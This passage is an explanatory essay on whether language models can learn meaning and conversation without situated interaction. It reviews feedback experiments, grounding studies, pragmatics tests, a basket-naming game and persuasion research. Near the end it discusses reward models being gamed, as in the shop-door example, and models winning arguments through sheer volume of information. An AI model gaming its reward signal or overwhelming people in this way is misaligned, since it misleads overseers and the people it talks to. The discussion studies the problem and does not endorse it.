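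The tests also miss a common kind of error. Fourtassi reports that at least 40% of the errors in children's ungrammatical utterances are omissions of a necessary element, as in *he a lion*, and that BLiMP and Zorro do not target these. They test constructions that children and small models seldom attempt. Feedback might therefore teach a model to stop leaving out *is*, and neither test would detect it. Judging sentences and producing them would then give different results, as in the comparison of training texts.

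A better test would use pairs based on mistakes that children and models actually make, such as *he is a lion* and *he a lion*, and would leave some constructions out of the reinforcement. If the model also improved on the omitted constructions, it would have learned something general. Liu and colleagues propose building tests from real errors but have not yet done so.

### What a score leaves out

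Even the best of these experiments reproduces only a small part of a child's exchange with a parent. A hungry or thirsty child who asks for milk and hears *Hm?* can see whether the parent is listening and try again. Liu and colleagues' model receives only a score for its utterance, never the parent's words, and then moves on to an unrelated utterance. A recast such as *yes, he is a lion* gives a child the correct form right after the error, when the two are easy to compare. The reward reduces the recast to a single score, which doesn't contain the correct form.

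The scoring also makes the problem easier in one respect. A typed utterance cannot be mispronounced or drowned out by noise, and it does not refer to anything in the room, so a low score is more likely to be about grammar than a parent's *hm?* is. But parents also respond with tone of voice, gaze, gestures and facial expressions, which might tell a child what went wrong. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that leaving all of this out could have made learning from replies look either easier or harder than it is.

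Bala, Heim and colleagues, in *Pragmatic Modelling in Language Learning*, found that as children develop, caregivers also change how often they give different kinds of feedback on children's questions and answers, and how complex that feedback is. A reward model trained on data from children of all ages and then kept fixed cannot adjust its feedback in this way.

Some earlier systems included more of the situation but less language. In *Listen, Interact and Talk*, Zhang, Yu and Xu (2017) trained an agent that saw the same picture as a teacher. The teacher might ask *where is apple*, and after a wrong answer it would give a penalty and say *no apple is on the east*. The agent learned from both the sentence and the penalty, and learned worse with either one alone. Copying the teacher taught it to produce sentences but not when to use them, and rewards alone do little for a learner that cannot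 yet form a sentence. In *Modeling the Interaction Between Perception-Based and Production-Based Learning*, Nikolaus and Fourtassi (2021) also combined learning from what a child perceives with learning from what it says. Liu and colleagues report that the models that received feedback in that study acquired several aspects of grammar in the same order as children.

No experiment has yet combined pictures, real caregivers' replies and a child-sized amount of language. Such an experiment could pair each learner with a yoked control, as in the babbling studies, and train both on several amounts of speech to measure how many extra words of speech improve grammar as much as one reply.

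## What large models show about meaning and conversation

The experiments with small models leave open whether enough text can make up for everything else a text-trained model lacks. Leading models are the best test of this because they have processed far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. In 2024, Beuls and Van Eecke argued that because large models learn without situated communicative interaction, they invent facts, reason poorly about logic and about what speakers mean, need enormous amounts of data, and reproduce biases.

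### The four faults since 2024

A language model produces every sentence by adding probable words, and nothing in this process marks whether the result is a fact, an opinion or a fantasy. It therefore produces invented facts in the same way as true statements. This account predicts errors wherever a false sentence is more probable than the true one, but not how many, so a falling error rate would not refute it. It also suggests that models should invent less about things they can perceive, but the evidence for this is mixed at best. In a game described in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to describe pictures of baskets to a partner. It sometimes described the wrong basket, or added new details to a description that had already worked.

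The prediction about logic has not held up well. The evidence that Beuls and Van Eecke cite comes from models of 2024 and earlier, and newer ones are much better at formal reasoning. They attribute the errors partly to models learning how words are distributed in text, which may differ from how objects and events are distributed in the world. This matters less for logic than for most subjects, because a proof is text. A program can also check each step, so developers can reward correct reasoning without giving the model a conversation partner. People make some of the same errors as the early models. Beuls and Van Eecke cite research in which both tended to overlook a fallacy when the conclusion was intuitive.

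Researchers cannot use leading models to test the claim that more direct contact with the world would let a model learn from less text, because developers usually add images and human feedback after the model has trained on all its text. To test the claim, researchers would have to train a model on less text and measure how much of the missing text images and feedback could replace.

On this account, models have biases because people wrote them into the training text. That is plausible, but interaction would not necessarily help, since a child who grows up among prejudiced people can pick up their prejudices too. A milder bias, towards the languages that dominate the training text, does fit the prediction. Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, tested how well eight models understand implied meaning in English and Mandarin Chinese. Three of Meta's Llama models, whose training data was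 only about 8% multilingual, averaged 57% in English and 44% in Chinese. Four Chinese models averaged 67% in English and 71% in Chinese. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 93% in both languages, so the bias is not inevitable.

### Which parts of a concept come through text

If a word's meaning depends partly on experience, text should teach some parts of it better than others. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, had four models rate about 4,442 words on 18 scales that people had already used in two large surveys. Seven scales covered general properties, such as how exciting or concrete a word is; six covered the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it; and five covered movement of different parts of the body. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had trained on text alone, while GPT-4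 and Gemini had also trained on images.

People disagree on such ratings, so the researchers checked whether a model's ratings were at least as close to an individual person's as one person's are to another's. GPT-4 met this standard on all seven general scales, four of the six sensory scales and two of the five movement scales. The other three models met it on two to four general scales and on none of the sensory or movement scales.

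Xu and colleagues also compared which words the models and people treated as similar. Pasta and roses both have a strong smell, but a person who considers all the senses together puts pasta closer to noodles. For the two OpenAI models, agreement with people was 0.13 standard deviations lower on sensory ratings than on general ones, and 1.87 lower on movement ratings. For the Google models, it fell by more than two standard deviations on both. Xu and colleagues suggest that people describe movements in words less often than other things. The models are several years old, so the scores are out of date, but a theory of situated learning would predict their order.

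Abstract words are a harder case. Beuls and Van Eecke argue that even conversations about democracy or eternity would be hollow without experience of things like authority and boredom. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 newer models to list four properties, situations or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns. For *art*, a person might list a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. The researchers sorted the answers into sensory and motor experience, feelings and inner states, social life, and verbal association. They then checked whether, for example, the words that led people to mention feelings also led the models to do so.

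The best model's average correlation with people was 0.38, and GPT-5.4's was 0.30, whereas two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. The models gave more verbal associations and fewer inner states than people did, and they resembled each other more than they resembled people. Bigger models did no better. The original participants had responded to German words, which might have lowered the agreement, but a second experiment based on a different human study gave almost the same result, 0.37 compared with 0.92 between people.

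The gap was much smaller when the models rated words instead. On 751 nouns and 14 scales, the best model reached 0.76, compared with about 0.87 between people, and larger models did better. For the 93 words that appeared in both tasks, models reached 78% of the human level in rating and 32% in listing. The models therefore have much of the information about how people experience abstract things, but they do not use it as people do when they answer freely. Chlapanis and colleagues also found internal features in two of Google's Gemma models that tracked the human ratings. Strengthening a feature linked to social life raised the share of social answers by 14.7 percentage points.

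Training a language model on a small set of human ratings can improve its ratings of sensory experience without any new sensory input. Wu, Conde and colleagues (*How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, 2026) gave GPT-4o-mini further training on people's ratings of about 2,400 words. On 1,572 test words, the correlation between the model's pattern of similarities and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings instead raised the English correlation to 0.58, so the model had learned more than a list of English answers.

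Some of the model's gain from training on ratings may come from learning how people fill in rating scales, so the gain does not prove that the text already contained the sensory knowledge. Another version of the model, trained on a question-and-answer task about the senses, improved little at giving ratings and did no better than the original on five of the 11 scales. The ratings also depended on people's own sensory experience, so the model still learned indirectly from that experience.

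How well a text-trained model appears to represent colour can depend heavily on the measure. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) compares models' internal arrangement of colour words with a standard map on which the distance between two colours reflects how different they look. The match was weak. It was closest in the middle layers and collapsed towards the output layers. Yet the middle layers contained enough information to classify colours with 96.7% accuracy. A model can therefore classify navy as a kind of blue without arranging the shades as people see them. Pavlick's example, in which a text model worked out other colour codes after being given a few, shows a similar mixture of knowledge and weak links to perception.

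*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that text models develop an organised internal representation of space. It tests whether a model represents a few basic directions and combines them, with *left* as the reverse of *right*. Such a structure would let a model interpret combinations it had never encountered, but the model could still fail to apply them to a scene.

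Models that process images as well as text have trouble with spatial relations. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) finds that none of the vision-language models it tests keeps more information about spatial relations than an unordered list of the words in a caption. Such a list is the same for *the cup is left of the plate* and *the plate is left of the cup*. The tested models include CLIP and LLaVA, which are old designs. *SpaceCast-Bench* (2026) reports that all the models it tests remain far below people in spatial reasoning. Models with special spatial training scored 25.7% to 29.1%, where guessing would give 25.9%. Recognizing a still scene well did not reliably help models predict how it would look after a change.

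### Working out what a speaker means

Beuls and Van Eecke expect a model trained on text to miss what a remark implies, as in their example of the locked laboratory door. If they are right, models should tend to take remarks literally.

Cao and colleagues tested this with 1,886 multiple-choice questions, half in English and half in Chinese. Some used short invented scenes, and others used dialogue from television comedies. In the longer dialogues, the model had to pick the right punchline, recognise irony, or work out why a speaker had broken a rule of conversation, for example by giving an irrelevant answer. Ten native speakers of each language answered the same questions about these dialogues. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

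| Task | Native speakers | Gemini 3.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Llama 3.3 70B | Average of eight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English punchlines | 66 | 78 | 62 | 27 | 42 |
| English irony | 85 | 95 | 85 | 48 | 54 |
| English broken rules | 79 | 87 | 65 | 47 | 53 |
| Chinese punchlines | 67 | 85 | 78 | 10 | 42 |
| Chinese irony | 90 | 95 | 78 | 35 | 52 |
| Chinese broken rules | 91 | 90 | 88 | 23 | 49 |

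Most models scored well below the native speakers, but Gemini outscored the native speakers on five of the six tasks. The researchers switched off or minimised the step-by-step reasoning that some of these models normally do, so the scores may understate what the models can do.

Memorization may have helped, though. The English dialogues came from *The Big Bang Theory*, whose transcripts are publicly available online. The researchers replaced the names and shortened the scenes but kept the wording, and the correct punchline was the one in the script. A model trained on the transcripts would have an advantage over a person who had to judge which line was funniest. Memorization cannot be the whole explanation, because Gemini also scored 97% on the invented English scenes.

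The kinds of mistakes the models make fit the prediction better than their scores do. On Chinese irony, 76% of the models' wrong answers were literal readings, compared with 15% of people's. Literal readings also made up a larger share of the models' errors than of people's on every task with longer dialogues, in both languages. Cao and colleagues suggest that models favour literal options because these share more words with the remark. Prompting models to think about the speaker's state of mind reduced the share of literal errors. In the invented scenes, the errors then shifted to other wrong readings, which shows that avoiding the literal meaning is easier than finding the intended one.

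A model can choose the intended meaning from a short list even though text lacks intentions. Conversation is harder because there is no list and the partner's needs change as it goes on.

### Agreeing on what to call things

When two people talk repeatedly about something with no obvious name, they settle on a short label for it. Psychologists call this temporary agreement a conceptual pact. It is part of the partners' common ground, the knowledge they assume they share. Zeng and colleagues studied how people and models form such pacts. A director described 12 baskets to a matcher, who had to pick out their pictures from a set that included four extra baskets and put them in the right order. Both partners could type as much as they liked, and they played four rounds with the same baskets in different orders.

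The 32 pairs of people got about 80% right in the first round and over 90% in the last, while using progressively fewer words. One pair ended up calling a basket *scary rodent*. The 18 pairs of GPT-5.2 models began at 92% and fell to 77%. They used about three times as many words as people in the first round and never became briefer. When a model directed a person, accuracy started at 85% and fell by about 15 percentage points per round, partly because the model began describing baskets in the wrong order. When a person directed a model, the pairs wrote the most and didn't improve.

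Repair, or sorting out misunderstandings, also went badly. The models routinely asked for confirmation whether or not there was doubt, and a matcher sometimes chose the wrong basket even after a director had cleared up the confusion. Some people who tried asking a model for clarification gave up. Zeng and colleagues also cite Shaikh and others (2025), who studied logs of real conversations and found that models made far fewer attempts than people to establish shared understanding. They also found that early failures to do so predicted trouble later.

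The fall in accuracy is probably due more to the settings than to a limitation of models in general. The researchers ran GPT-5.2 without its reasoning step so that it would reply quickly. In follow-up runs with low, medium and high reasoning, accuracy in the last round was 92%, 92% and 100%. There were only one or two runs at each level, but they suggest that a model can keep track of the baskets when it reasons, although GPT-5.2 still didn't learn to be brief.

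Other studies find the same wordiness but disagree about whether models can form pacts. *TRACE* (2026) cites an experiment in which pairs of people improved from 78% to 96% over six rounds, while pairs of models developed no comparable shared names. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) describes GPT-5 agents that succeed at the task without forming pacts with a particular partner. But Zeng and colleagues report a study by Jones and others (2026) in which pairs of models improved over 50 rounds and became more consistent in their wording, though pairs of one person and one model did poorly.

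Part of the disagreement comes from the instructions given to the models. In *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (2026), GPT-5.5 received either a general instruction to be informative but concise or a direct one to shorten and reuse its descriptions. With the general instruction, it kept writing full captions. With the direct one, it shortened them to labels such as *bunny red eye* and stayed accurate. The model could be brief, but without the direct instruction it did not infer from the conversation that its partner no longer needed the full description.

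This is close to the fault that Beuls and Van Eecke predicted, but it may have an easier remedy than learning language from scratch through interaction. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* suggests that developers reward models only for success, so training doesn't encourage them to save the listener effort. Zeng and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Hua and others trained models to use accurate but concise expressions, and the models' messages became up to 26% shorter.

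### Changing a listener's mind

Speakers usually want to have an effect on their listeners, and the best models are now more persuasive than people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people, comparing models with ordinary people, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The models were more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could earn £1,000 bonuses. In a final study, a model was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to donate to Save the Children.

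This shows that a system can persuade people without a childhood of situated interaction. It is weaker evidence that the models read their listeners well. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the advantage to how quickly a model can supply large amounts of information. After coaching, experts could match a model limited to human speed and message length. Writing a lot may suit a listener who is weighing up an issue, but the basket game penalised it, since someone looking for a basket needs only a couple of words.

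### What adding images changes

Xu and colleagues compared older, text-only models with newer ones also trained on images. GPT-4 agreed with people more than GPT-3.5 did, and the gain was largest on the scales most closely related to vision, such as how easy something is to picture. The strength of a scale's relation to vision accounted for 70% of the variation in gains between scales for the GPT models and 26% for Gemini and PaLM. The comparison does not isolate what perception adds, because the newer models differ from the older ones in more than images, and the companies have not published enough about the training to separate the causes.

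Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, used a better design. They compared each of seven models trained on images with the text-only model it was built from. The test was entirely in text. A model read a description of a scene, perhaps one with a dog, and had to answer a question about the dog as well as the same question about a canine or an animal. It scored a point only if it answered the correct version of a question right and also answered *no* to four versions in which the word was wrong.

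Six of the seven image-trained models beat their text-only partners on a test that contained no images. But most pairs did about equally well when simply asked whether a cat is an animal or a vehicle. The internal arrangement of categories was also nearly identical within each pair (correlations of 0.95 to 0.99). Qin and colleagues conclude that the models already had the knowledge and that training on images helped them use it. However, this training also includes a lot of text, such as captions and answers to questions about pictures, so the advantage may instead come from more practice at answering questions about scenes.

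Other studies also found modest benefits from images. *Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing* (2024) reports that vision-language models tended to match people's brain responses to concepts better than language-only models did, even without a picture. Chlapanis and colleagues found that training on images did not close the gap between what models and people list for abstract words.

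Adding a large set of images to a language model's training data adds text as well as perceptual input, because some pictures contain signs, labels and captions. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) describes models that were trained only on pictures and learned which written words go together and which kinds of objects they name. Some of this knowledge may come from text inside the images.

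### Whether ratings can replace a partner

Developers now train leading models on text, images, human judgements and tasks in simulated environments, such as writing and running code on a computer. A model's failures are therefore more informative about text than its successes, because if a model cannot do something even with this extra training, text alone would probably not have been enough.

Beuls and Van Eecke accept that their original argument would not hold for a model with human-like sensory input and a human-like goal in communicating. They doubt that current additions to models come close to providing either. They are more concerned about the goal, because they see no reason in principle why sensors could not record what people perceive.

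Human-feedback training has some features of a conversation. A rater's judgement depends on what the model has just produced, as a contingent response does, and the rater wants something from the answer. But the process is closer to marking essays than to talking, because the rater usually judges a finished answer instead of replying to it, and a reward model does most of the scoring.

Beuls and Van Eecke object that any such scoring rule can be gamed. In their example, a shop judges how busy it is by how often its door opens. This is a good measure until the owner rewards the staff for raising the number, because they can then open and close the door themselves. Language is so varied that Beuls and Van Eecke think it highly unlikely that any stand-in for successful communication would be safe from this problem. Using real conversations for every judgement would avoid the stand-in but would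 be far too slow for models that need so much data. They suggest realistic simulations of interaction as a possible solution, though these would need more computation.

The wordy basket directors may be an example of this problem. A rater who judges one description has no reason to mark it down for being thorough. Only a partner reading the same description for the fourth time finds it tiresome, and a rule that scores answers one at a time does not capture this.

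Real partners can also be gamed. A child may learn that whining works better than asking, and the persuasion experiments suggest that sheer quantity of information can win people over. But a partner can notice this and stop responding, whereas a fixed reward model keeps giving the same score.

Simulated environments give feedback that is harder to game. If a program crashes, the model has failed, however good its explanation sounds. Unlike pretraining, this training also gives the model a task to complete and results that depend on its own actions. But it usually includes no partner whose intentions the model has to work out. That may help explain why models have become so good at formal reasoning but still continue after a listener has heard enough, though nobody has separated the effects of the different kinds of training.

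Training on human judgements may make models less like people in some respects. Chlapanis and colleagues found that pretrained models gave moderately more human-like answers about abstract words than the versions that developers had trained further. The pretrained models could do the task only with sample answers, which may account for some of the difference. If the finding holds up, some of the gap between chatbots and people comes from training them to be assistants, and tests of chatbots overstate the limits of learning from text.
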